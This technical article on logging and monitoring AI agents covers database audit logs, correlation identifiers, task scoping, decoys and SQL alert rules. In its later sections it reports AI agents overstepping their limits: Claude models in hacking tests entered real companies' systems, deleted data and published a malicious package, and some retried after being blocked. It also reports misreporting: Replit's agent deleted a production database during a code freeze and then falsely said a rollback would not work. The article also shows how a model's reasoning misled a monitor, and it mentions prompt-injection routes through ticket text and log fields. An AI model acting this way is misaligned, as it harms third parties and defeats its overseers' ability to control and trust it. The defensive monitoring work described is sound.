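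PgBouncer's *FAQ* explains how to match a client to a database connection with two console commands. The commands show only current connections, so they won't help with an alert about yesterday's activity unless someone saved their output at the time.

The usual remedy is to put the caller's identity into the database session. PostgreSQL's `application_name` setting is a short label that administrators can include in every log line. By default, PgBouncer tracks this setting and four others for each client. Citus Data's *PgBouncer Connection Pooler for Postgres Now Supports More Session Vars* (2024) explains that PgBouncer can track only the settings whose new values PostgreSQL reports to it. A company that creates its own variable for the ticket number therefore can't rely on PgBouncer to keep it with the right caller.

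A label can also end up on the wrong person's queries. Suppose the support agent sets a variable to "maria" for the length of the session and reads a record. The pool then lends the same connection to a request on behalf of another employee, Tom. If the software forgets to replace the variable, the database will attribute Tom's queries to Maria. This is worse than having no name, because an investigator would believe it. django-rls-tenants' *Connection Pooling*, the documentation of a library that separates customers' data in web applications, warns of this leak. Its remedy is PostgreSQL's `SET LOCAL` command, whose effect ends with the transaction:

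```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL application_name = 'support-agent/maria/T-20418';
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = $1;
COMMIT;
```

With the label in the log line and parameters switched on, the invented entry becomes:

```
2026-12-01 14:01:58 UTC shop_pool support-agent/maria/T-20418 LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,READ,SELECT,,,SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = $1,4471
```

An investigator can now check whether customer 4471 is the one on ticket T-20418. But the calling program supplies the label, and the database has verified nothing on the line except the account `shop_pool`, so a thief with that account's password could write any label. If the model writes its own SQL, a prompt injection could also get it to change the label in the middle of a task. A gateway or fixed code should set the label, and the agent should not be able to run `SET` commands.

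### Cloud APIs

Cloud providers usually keep records of administration apart from records of data access. On Google Cloud, pgAudit records SQL commands and queries, while Cloud Audit Logs records administrative and maintenance operations on the database instance, according to Google's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit*. If an agent deletes a table, the evidence is in pgAudit's log, but evidence that it deleted the whole instance is in Cloud Audit Logs. pgAudit records nothing on Google's service until an administrator sets a flag, creates the extension and chooses what to log.

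AWS's CloudTrail similarly separates management events, such as creating an account or changing its permissions, from data events, such as reading a stored file. It records management events by default, but customers have to turn on data events and pay for them. With the defaults, a company could see that an agent created a new access key but not that it downloaded every customer contract. The better compromise is to turn on data events for the few places that hold sensitive data.

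Some providers have begun to mark agent traffic. According to Microsoft's reference page for its directory logs, audit events include an "agentType" property for both the party that acted and the object it acted on. Another property, "blueprintId", lets an analyst find every agent made from the same template. A program that collects these logs through Microsoft's API must add a particular header to its requests to receive two of the agentType values, including the one for an agent's user account. Without the header, a search for that value will find nothing, even if the accounts are active.

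Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules can miss agents entirely because the rules filter on older account types. Changing the filters fixes this without new logging. However, this guidance uses the value "agent ID user" for agent identities, while the reference page uses "agentIDuser" for an agent's user account, which is separate from the agent identity. Graeber's test events match the reference page. A security team should copy the values from an event that its own agent has generated.

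### SaaS applications

A SaaS customer gets the log fields that the vendor has chosen, after whatever delay the vendor's systems impose, and for as long as the vendor keeps them. The customer can't install an extension or add a prefix to the log lines. Microsoft Purview, which collects audit records from Exchange and other Microsoft products, includes fields for the agent and its blueprint. When a product's log has no such field, the customer can still distinguish the agent by giving it a separate account or registering it as a separate application.

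Delay, retention and access to detailed records vary between products such as Google Workspace, Salesforce and GitHub, and often between subscription plans for the same product, so a company has to check them for its own plan. It can measure the delay by having the agent perform a harmless action and noting when the record becomes searchable. If the ticketing system's records arrive after an hour, the hypothetical support agent will have made about 200 more calls, on average, before an alert based on those records can fire.

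Log retention matters because people often discover incidents late. If a shop learns in June that its agent exposed customer records in January, a vendor that keeps logs for 90 days will have deleted the evidence. Companies can avoid this by copying the logs to their own storage as they arrive, provided the agent has no access to that storage.

### Correlation identifiers

A correlation identifier saves an investigator from guessing which entries belong together. Kühlewind and Birkholz's records contain a trace identifier, which is the same for the whole task, and a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to this one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar scheme for calls between agents, with one identifier for the workflow, one for the current step and one for the step that called it. In the invented shop, the records for the kettle ticket could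 look like this:

| Event | Trace | Event ID | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria assigns the ticket to the agent | T-20418 | e1 | none |
| The agent calls the refund tool | T-20418 | e2 | e1 |
| The refund tool calls the payments API | T-20418 | e3 | e2 |
| The agent drafts a reply | T-20418 | e4 | e1 |

The trace identifier groups the four events, and the parent identifiers show which event caused which. For example, they show that the refund tool made the payment call in response to the agent's request.

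Zhao constructs a case in which an investigator needs three logs. A firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, through a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, the authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and hash match in all three logs, so the email complied with the policy.

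For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. The authorization server's log, which is complete for that period, has no grant, so the email broke the policy. For a third email, the agent's log has neither a grant reference nor a correlation identifier, and the firm has lost the authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao concludes that nobody can decide whether this email complied. The firm can't treat the missing grant as a violation, because the lost log might have recorded one.

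Identifiers are harder to keep consistent across companies. Web software has a standard way to pass a trace identifier between services, but Kühlewind and Birkholz note that it would need to be extended to carry identity, delegation and authorization state. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list joining audit logs across organisations as an open problem. The invented shop can't make its payments company record the ticket number `T-20418`, but it can save any request number the payments API returns and put the ticket number in a reference field if the API has one.

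A shared identifier also reduces customers' privacy, since every company that receives it can link its records about the same customer. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier when the services don't need to match records with each other. The shop would keep the table that connects the identifiers.

An identifier is also only as reliable as the software that attached it. A compromised harness could attach a legitimate ticket's number to a fraudulent refund. The order number is a useful check because the payments company has it from the original sale.

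### An email that seemed to come from Microsoft

Graeber's staged email from May 2026 shows how much an investigator can learn by joining three logs from the same vendor. The Exchange record in Purview contained the time, 15:27:05 UTC, the outside recipient and the subject, "Here is your invoice". It also showed that the sender chose not to save a copy in the sent items folder, where the mailbox's owner might have noticed it. But the sender's network address, 40.126.23.26, belonged to Microsoft. An investigator who looked only at this record could conclude that the email came from inside Microsoft's infrastructure, or could spend hours investigating an address that didn't identify the sender.

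The agent had sent the email through Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's cloud products. Graeber found the matching record in Graph's activity log using identifiers for the request and the access token. The Graph record gave the caller's IP address as 51.3.97.221, while Exchange had recorded the IP address of the Microsoft service that passed on the request.

The token identifier also matched a sign-in log record from 15:26:45, which contained the agent's name, "Agent001", its blueprint and the permissions in its token. Graeber inferred from the record's agent fields that the agent was acting on behalf of a human user.

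The values that connect the records appear under different field names:

| Value | Exchange record | Graph record | Sign-in record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | `UniqueTokenId` | `SignInActivityId` | `UniqueTokenIdentifier` |
| Request identifier | `ClientRequestId` | `ClientRequestId` | None used |
| Session identifier | `SessionId` | `SessionId` | `SessionId` |
| Agent's identifier | `AgentId` | `AppId` | `AppId` |
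| User's directory identifier | `TokenObjectId` | `UserId` | `UserId` |

Searches on several obvious fields would have failed. The Graph record's own "UniqueTokenId" field is empty. The "AppId" in the Exchange record identifies Microsoft Graph rather than the agent. "UserId" is an email address in the Exchange record and a directory identifier in the other two.

Matching by time would also have been unreliable. The sign-in record has a second timestamp, "TimeGenerated", of 15:28:55. Sorting the records by that field would put the agent's sign-in nearly two minutes after it sent the email. The Exchange and Graph records list the token's time of issue as 15:21:45, exactly five minutes before the sign-in, probably to allow for differences between clocks. The invented support agent makes about 17 calls every five minutes on average, so a five-minute error would leave an investigator with many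 candidate calls.

Graeber had both the token identifier and the request identifier. An agent can make many calls with one token, so the token identifier may match hundreds of Graph records, and the request identifier is used to find the record of the call that sent the email. But a caller can supply its own value for the request identifier, so a match on that value alone is weaker evidence.

The Exchange and sign-in records share the token identifier, so an investigator could have joined them directly and found the same outside address. The Graph record is still worth collecting because it gives the address that used the token, and the sign-in record gives only the address that obtained it. The two addresses were the same in this test. They would probably have differed if somebody had stolen the token and used it from another computer, and that difference would be evidence of the theft.

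The evidence of how the agent got Graeber's authority was in the directory's audit log, not in any of these records. An entry called "Add delegated permission grant", from about 20 minutes before the email, gives the acting party's display name as "Azure ESTS Service" and has Graeber's user name in a separate field. The entry doesn't contain the token identifier, because the consent came before the token existed, so an investigator has to find the entry through the user and the blueprint.

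The test is a limited model for other companies because Microsoft ran all the systems involved and Graeber knew what had happened before looking. The sign-in record places the outside address in Ashburn, Virginia, but doesn't show whose machine it was. The records describe the calling software as PowerShell on a Mac, but the caller supplies that description and can falsify it.

### Join keys to test before an incident

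A join key is a value that appears in two logs and connects their entries. It is best to check for missing or empty keys before an incident, because nobody can add them to old records. To run this check, the invented shop could have its agent open a test customer's record, update a test ticket and refund $1 on a test order. An analyst would then start with each target system's entry, as in a real investigation, and try to trace it back to the agent, the user and the ticket.

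These are the keys to try:

- **Token identifier:** whether it connects the target system's entry to the authorization server's record of issuing the token.
- **Request identifier:** whether the harness, gateway and target system all record the same one for a single call.
- **Trace or ticket number:** whether it survives the connection pool, the tools and the boundary with another company.
- **Agent and user identifiers:** whether each log uses a name, an email address or a directory number, and whether the shop has a table that converts between them.
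- **Order number, customer number or attachment hash:** whether it can connect the entries when the technical identifiers are missing.

A single test action on a quiet system can give false confidence, because matching by time works when there is only one event to match. The shop should have two copies of the agent handle two tickets at the same moment, for different employees. It should also send two employees' requests through the same pooled connection in quick succession, which would show whether the first employee's label is still attached to the second employee's request.

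The analyst should save the working searches, along with the field names and time differences they depend on, and rerun them whenever a vendor changes its log format or the organization changes the agent's credentials. If a search fails, the organization can add a field at the gateway or ask the vendor for one. If neither is possible, it can give the agent an account that nothing else uses, so that fewer log entries can be mistaken for the agent's.

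## Detecting access outside the agent's task

In the invented shop, the support agent working on the kettle ticket opens the record of customer 4471, who wrote the ticket, and then the record of customer 2209, who has nothing to do with it. The agent's permissions allow both reads, so a search for refused calls won't find the second read.

This can happen even when a company has written a correct policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The system that issues the credential turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and will deliver any document to anyone. The survey gives the missing requirement as E ⊆ P, where E is everything the credentials and checks allow in practice and P is everything the approved policy allows.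 In the shop, E includes reading any customer's record at any time, but P includes reading only the record of the customer on the ticket. Access outside the task is any action in E but not in P.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of frameworks for building agents, found that they restrict which tools an agent can call but don't by default check whether each call is authorised. For example, such a framework could block an agent from using the refund tool but wouldn't by default detect a customer lookup with the wrong customer number.

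### Three ways to write down the intended scope

A monitor needs a definition of the agent's intended access that a program can compare with a log. The simplest is a list of what an agent in a given role may use. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes the usual practice of giving an agent a fixed set of credentials for every tool its role might need. A role list is easy to review, and it would expose a support agent that read the payroll. But the support role needs access to every customer's record, so the list permits the agent to read customer 2209's record even if its current task doesn't require it. Noyan therefore treats the role's permissions as an upper limit, and adds a classifier that narrows them for the current task and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions.

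A company can also derive the scope from past runs, by recording which permissions the agent used over a month and treating the rest as unnecessary. Nobody has to write any rules, but the scope can omit permissions needed for rare tasks, such as a product recall that happens every two years, and include any the agent used by mistake. Agents also often use more privilege than they need, and a scope learned from their runs would include the excess. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

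Of these methods, only deriving the scope from the current task excludes customer 2209. For the kettle ticket, the scope would be customer 4471, order 7731 and a refund of up to $100. But nobody knows at the start everything the task will require. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may learn which resource it needs only after seeing some intermediate results.

The text of a task can also come from an untrustworthy person. If a language model derives the scope from the whole ticket, a customer could widen it by writing "please also check account 2209". *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a safeguard for coding agents in which the harness sets a limit on the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool output. Sub-agents can receive authority only within that limit. The shop could similarly derive the scope only from fields that its ticketing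 system fills in, such as the signed-in customer's number.

Even an honest, complete description of a task may not determine a single scope because, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out, the smallest sufficient set of permissions may not be unique. To check a delivery address, for example, the support agent could read either the customer's profile or the shipping record. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other, so the shop has to choose one or accept both.

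For most companies, the agent's role is a sensible outer limit on what it can access. Writing a scope for each task takes more work, but it is worth doing for the few resources where a wrong read would do real harm, such as customer records. Past runs are most useful for finding permissions that the role grants but the agent has never used, which someone can then consider removing.

### Binding the scope to a session or a task

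*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) grants an agent permissions as it needs them. The system sits between the agent and services such as Gmail and Slack, and holds the user's credentials so that the agent never has access to them. The agent starts with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of its tool calls, and MiniScope computes the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them.

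MiniScope groups tool calls by the scopes that permit them and treats a scope that permits more calls as more sensitive. It then decides which scopes to include by solving an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem. If the plan requires a permission that the user hasn't granted before, MiniScope asks for approval. It then checks every call against the granted permissions and forwards only the calls they cover.

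Zhu and colleagues tested this on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the permissions directly. Proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better, though still without a guarantee. The solver also identified six real deployments in which connectors, the components that link assistants to outside services, had more permissions than they needed.

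Confirmation requests interrupt users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, many people would probably start approving requests without reading them.

MiniScope restricts access only at the level of the scopes it grants. Zhu and colleagues state that it doesn't directly prevent attacks that mislead the model into making extra calls within the same scope. If the shop's agent received a "read customers" scope for the kettle ticket, MiniScope would let it read customer 2209.

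Stopping that read requires checking the customer number itself. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that do this, including Progent, which tests conditions on each tool call and requires approval before anyone widens the policy. In the shop, a gateway could store "customer 4471" while ticket T-20418 is open and refuse lookups with any other number.

Binding the scope to a task helps with monitoring even if the gateway only logs calls outside that scope. The grant is a dated record of what the agent was supposed to do, and the gateway can attach the grant's identifier to each call. An analyst can then compare an action with the scope that applied at the time, instead of having to reconstruct that scope weeks later.

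When several agents work on one task, the task's scope has to limit their combined actions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Together they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. To detect this, a monitor has to group actions by task as well as by agent.

### Checking configurations before the agent runs

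The more an agent's permissions exceed its needs, the more off-task actions can succeed. A company can look for excess permissions in advance by comparing the agent's list of tools with its job description. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, tested how well simple rules do this.

The dataset contains 1,187 configurations from six sources. Each configuration lists an agent's task or role and its capabilities, and the rules had to flag the capabilities that the agent didn't need. Precision is the share of flagged capabilities that are unnecessary, and recall is the share of unnecessary capabilities that a method flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

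About 43% of the capabilities were unnecessary, so a method that flags everything has a precision of 0.430, a recall of 1.000 and an F1 of 0.601. Five rules used together had a precision of 0.511, a recall of 0.910 and an F1 of 0.654. About 51 of every 100 capabilities the rules flagged were unnecessary, compared with 43 when everything is flagged, and the rules missed 9% of the unnecessary capabilities. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, did somewhat better, with an F1 of 0.695 on nearly the same data.

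The pooled scores conceal large differences between the sources:

| Source | F1, flagging everything | F1, combined rules | Basis for calling a capability unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | 0.388 | 0.448 | Two language models agreed |
| n8n, a workflow tool | 0.154 | 0.411 | Two language models agreed |
| MCP servers | 0.654 | 0.644 | Two language models agreed |
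| InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark | 0.750 | 0.961 | The benchmark's own tool lists |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | 0.574 | 0.570 | The agent didn't use it in a recorded run |
| Synthetic configurations | 0.763 | 0.842 | The researchers had added it |

On the MCP servers and SWE-agent data, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. Their best score, on InjecAgent, is hard to interpret because the tool the agent needs always comes first in the list. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest gets a perfect score without examining any names or permissions. Zhao and colleagues reported this flaw in their own data. They consider only the CrewAI and n8n results to be evidence about the methods, but the two models that labelled the data agreed least on those sources. They also warn that an agent in the SWE-agent data may still need a capability it didn't use in one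 run.

These results justify using such rules to draw up a list for a person to review before deployment, but not to remove permissions automatically, since about half the flags are wrong. Zhao writes in the paper on auditable claims that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but "only a run record shows what it did." The test contains no actions, so its results don't measure how well a monitor would detect an agent leaving its task.

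### Claude models that left their tests

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four of its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also didn't say which systems were in scope.

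Anthropic assessed these incidents in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then got into a real security company's database. An internal research model entered unrelated third parties' systems after its own target had shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

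*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its test runs, not through a live alert. Anthropic began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It found the three incidents, the earliest from April, the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

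The first review missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which took place in January. Anthropic found this incident in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and is now investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million candidates from this search and found no other case as serious.

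These incidents count against the claim that target systems' records provide strong signals. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity from their own logs, and the incidents were discovered in transcripts on the agent's side. The public repository did better, since its security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour. A log entry is useful only if someone has written a rule that searches for it, and the operator, unlike an outside company, can know what the agent was supposed to be doing. Here the operator's rule would have been simple, because any connection to the public internet was out of scope. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of the test logs among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

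Another Anthropic experiment supports monitoring actions. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. When the monitor could see the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. However, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had remarked on the harm it was doing, and would probably have missed it from the actions alone. A company that records both reasoning and actions should therefore check the actions without the reasoning as well as the full transcript.

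Stating the scope in writing affected the models' behaviour, but not reliably. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder was three turns old. An instruction in the prompt is worth having, but the shop should still enforce the limit outside the model.

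Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew much of that account and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. A monitor doesn't need to determine why the models acted as they did to raise an alert, because the systems were out of scope either way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that test, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

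### Signals and the log fields they need

Five kinds of event suggest that an agent has left its task. Each also has innocent causes:

| Signal | Log fields | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A refused call, followed by another route to the same thing | Agent, task number, time, resource, decision and reason, for both calls | The agent corrects a mistake in its first call |
| First use of a resource | Agent, resource, action, and a history of earlier use | The agent has a new tool or a new kind of ticket |
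| A read of a record unrelated to the task | Task number, identifier of the record, identifier of the person or item on the task | Two customers share an order |
| Bulk export | Query or export method, rows or bytes returned, destination | An employee asked for a report |
| Any touch of a decoy record | Agent, credential, source address, decoy's identifier, action | A backup copies everything |

A refused request is weak evidence of misuse, because tokens expire and models write faulty calls. It becomes more suspicious when the agent then gets the same information another way. For example, the shop's database might refuse the agent's query for staff addresses, and two minutes later the agent finds them in an old ticket. The refusal is in the database's log and the successful lookup is in the ticketing system's, so an analyst needs a shared task number to connect them. If the agent used a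 credential it was never given to reach the ticket, the event is also privilege escalation.

How often this happens depends on the model. Anthropic tested how a filter from its coding product, which can block an action before it runs, would have affected the incidents. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, and in a limited number of replays the model often responded by trying similar actions. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. In simulated tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (a restricted environment), Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. When a company changes its agent's model, the usual pattern of refusals will probably change too.

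An agent's first use of a resource is a good signal for resources it uses repeatedly, such as tables, API methods and storage folders. The signal is useless for individual customers, since nearly every ticket involves a new one. It also doesn't work with a shared account, because it requires a history of this agent's activity alone. It needs no statistics, unlike the behavioural baselines that compare how often an agent does something.

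A bulk export can be one large query or thousands of small ones. For the large query, the log must include the number of rows returned, which pgAudit records only if an administrator turns that option on. For the small ones, the monitor can count how many different customers' records the agent opened for each ticket, which should be one in the invented shop. The share of the table copied matters as well as the number of rows. The real company that Opus 4.7 entered had only 433 users, so an alert set at 1,000 rows would have missed a copy of its entire user list.

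#### Decoy records

A decoy is a record, file or account that looks real but has no legitimate use. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) explains that any contact with a decoy is therefore suspicious, whereas other methods have to distinguish suspicious behaviour from a large amount of normal activity.

In one study, researchers put decoy files in Amazon's cloud storage and had a language model investigate each access to them. The system fully reconstructed nine of ten staged scenarios, which included listing, reading and deleting files, and took four to five minutes to produce a report. The researchers scored the results themselves and had no baseline for comparison. The scenarios also imitated intruders with stolen credentials rather than an AI agent that had strayed from its task.

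Manivannan and Alharthi make two observations that apply to any cloud log. An intruder who uses several temporary credentials will look like several people if the analyst groups events by credential alone, so they group events by identity, credential, source address and resource together. They also warn that outsiders can write part of the log, because whoever creates a file chooses its name and the cloud provider records that name exactly. A file name can therefore carry a prompt injection to a language model that reads the log. They propose marking such fields as untrusted data and limiting their length, but their prototype didn't do this.

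The invented shop could add a fictitious customer, number 9005, who never writes a ticket. If the agent looks up that number, pgAudit will log it as a parameter. But if the agent runs a query that returns the whole customer table, pgAudit will log the query and not the customers it returned, so an alert that searches for "9005" won't fire. The shop would need the row count to catch that query.

A decoy also must not appear in the agent's ordinary searches. If the fictitious customer is called John Smith, the agent will eventually find the record while looking for a real John Smith. A decoy can't detect an intruder or agent that never touches it, so the absence of an alert is no evidence that the agent has stayed within its task.

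### A rule for the support agent

The security team can set up an alert for reads that break the shop's rule that the agent may read only the record of the customer on the ticket. The team first builds two tables from the logs. One, here called `customer_reads`, comes from pgAudit and has the time, the agent and the ticket number from the label on each log line, and the customer number from the logged parameter. The other, `ticket_openings`, comes from the ticketing system and has the number of the customer who was signed in when the ticket was opened. The agent must not be able to edit either table.

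```sql
SELECT r.read_at, r.ticket_id,
       r.customer_id AS record_read,
       t.customer_id AS customer_on_ticket
FROM customer_reads r
LEFT JOIN ticket_openings t ON t.ticket_id = r.ticket_id
WHERE r.agent = 'support-agent'
  AND (t.ticket_id IS NULL
       OR r.customer_id IS DISTINCT FROM t.customer_id);
```

The query returns every read in which the two customer numbers differ. `LEFT JOIN` keeps reads whose ticket number is missing or invented, which an ordinary join would drop. `IS DISTINCT FROM` also catches reads with no customer number, such as a query for the whole table. `<>` would leave out any read where either customer number is missing, because the database treats a comparison with a missing number as unknown.

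The rule relies on accurate ticket labels, but a thief who wrote false ones would still need a real ticket from each customer whose record they wanted to read. Reads for new tickets will seem to have no ticket until the ticketing system's records arrive, so the rule should run only after that.

Now suppose customer 5102 opens ticket T-20533 about a toaster that arrived dented. It was a birthday present, and the customer selects order 8120 on the ticket form. To find out how the buyer paid, the agent opens the record of customer 3960. The rule fires:

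| read_at | ticket_id | record_read | customer_on_ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-12-01 15:20:44 | T-20533 | 3960 | 5102 |

The analyst looks up order 8120 and finds that customer 3960 bought it and customer 5102 received it. The agent opened the buyer's record once and no other customer's. The analyst also checks the agent's draft reply, because even after a reasonable read, the agent could leak the buyer's address or the present's price to the recipient. The reply only offers a replacement, so the analyst closes the alert as a legitimate exception. If one ticket in a hundred concerns a present, the shop will get about four such alerts a day.

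The alert should still fire when the ticket mentions one of the other customer's orders, because the customer writes the ticket. Otherwise, anyone who knew or guessed an order number could get the agent to open a stranger's record without triggering the rule. Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice has the same problem. The user has already approved Alice as the recipient, so a trusted directory may supply her address, but a request in a document to copy in Bob can't authorize the agent to send him the summary.

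The exception should therefore depend on the shop's order records, which the customer can't edit. The team can add this condition to the end of the query:

```sql
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM orders o
    WHERE o.order_id = t.order_id
      AND o.buyer_id = r.customer_id
      AND o.recipient_id = t.customer_id)
```

The condition lets the agent open the buyer's record when the recipient of a present complains, but not the recipient's record when the buyer complains. If it allowed both, a person could send a stranger a cheap present and then complain about it to get at the stranger's record. A more thorough fix would be to give the agent a tool that returns only the payment method for an order, so that it never has to open the buyer's record.

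## Detecting harmful changes to sensitive data

The shop can flag a read just because it has the wrong customer number, but a change can do harm even when the customer is the right one. The support agent in the example might replace that customer's address with a wrong one. It also makes harmless changes on every ticket, such as adding notes, so the shop has to decide which changes should trigger an alert before it writes any rules.

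### Ranking changes

Ranking changes requires knowing how sensitive the data is, how many records each change affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it also affects backups or logs.

Whether anyone can undo a change is the hardest of these to judge. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed data. If the support agent saves a wrong delivery address, the shop can put the old one back, but the third condition fails if a parcel has already gone to the wrong address.

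Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' calls into five classes. R0 is for reads, R1 for changes that meet all three conditions, and R2 for changes that leave a limited difference the company has agreed to accept. R3 is for destructive calls within a closed system when the only evidence is the tool's own description. R4 includes anything sent to outsiders and any call the classifier doesn't recognise. A call with several effects is classed by the worst one.

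Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply the same principle to the steps needed to undo an action. Each step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) between 0, for irreversible, and 1. The whole sequence π gets the lowest score of any step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*)

If the steps score 1, 0.9 and 0, the sequence scores 0. Their average, 0.63, would suggest that most of the damage was repairable.

The shop should also rank a change by its worst feature. Deleting the audit log takes one command and affects one object, so an average could put it below a routine update of fifty tickets. This is an invented ranking for the support agent, in a shop with 8,000 customers:

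| Change | Data | Records | Can the shop undo it? | Backups or logs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a ticket | Routine | 1 | Yes | No | Log it |
| Change a customer's address | Personal | 1 | Yes, until a parcel goes out | No | Alert if the customer isn't on the ticket |
| Refund $60 | Money | 1 | Only if the customer returns it | No | Add it to a running total |
| Change every customer's address | Personal | 8,000 | Only from a backup | No | Hold it for approval |
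| Delete a backup or audit log | All kinds | 1 | No | Yes | Refuse it and alert someone at once |

People will disagree about some rankings. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft classes in the project's tool registry, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. The shop should write its assumptions beside each ranking.

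### Why the arguments matter more than the name of the call

These two invented database updates differ only in their `WHERE` clause:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 4471;
UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Mill Lane' WHERE id IS NOT NULL;
```

The first changes one customer's address. The second gives all 8,000 customers the same address, because every customer has a number. Both are updates to the same column, so an account that may run the first can usually run the second too. pgAudit would put both in its write class:

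```
AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,WRITE,UPDATE,,,UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Mill Lane' WHERE id = 4471,<none>,1
AUDIT: SESSION,2,1,WRITE,UPDATE,,,UPDATE customers SET address = '12 Mill Lane' WHERE id IS NOT NULL,<none>,8000
```

The last number is pgAudit's optional row count, which here is the number of rows changed. An alert for any update of more than one customer would catch the second statement, but a rule that searched for updates without a `WHERE` clause would miss it. Neither entry contains the old addresses, so the shop couldn't use this log to restore them.

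*Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a "reversibility ratio" for an agent's task, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the task begins. The ratio may help in choosing tools, but a monitor can't rely on it, because the same update tool can make either of these changes. MCP's tool labels have a similar weakness. A developer can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the label covers every call to that tool. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the resulting class differed from the one in their registry for 118 of them. In 20 cases, the labels would have let a call proceed when the registry required approval.

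The first word of a database command doesn't always show whether the command changes data. A statement that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads, but it can call a function that deletes rows. An alert rule should use the number of rows changed and the tables affected wherever the log includes them.

### Replit's agent and SaaStr's database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for SaaS businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the records in the app's live production database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes.

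SaaStr explains that the agent had direct access to the production database during development because development and production shared a single database. This access let it change or destroy live data without stealing a credential. Published reports don't identify the database account it used.

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's messages about the incident. After its queries returned no data, the agent ran `npm run db:push` without permission. This command uses Drizzle, a tool that changes a database's structure to match an app's code. The agent wrote that it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle reported "No changes detected". Lemkin learned of the loss from the agent, which reported that the database appeared empty. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent admitted wiping records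 on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

This confession is poor evidence of the cause. If the database looked empty before the agent ran the command, something else may have emptied it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he was able to recover the data, Fortune (2025) reported. According to 80 Level, the rollback happened the next day.

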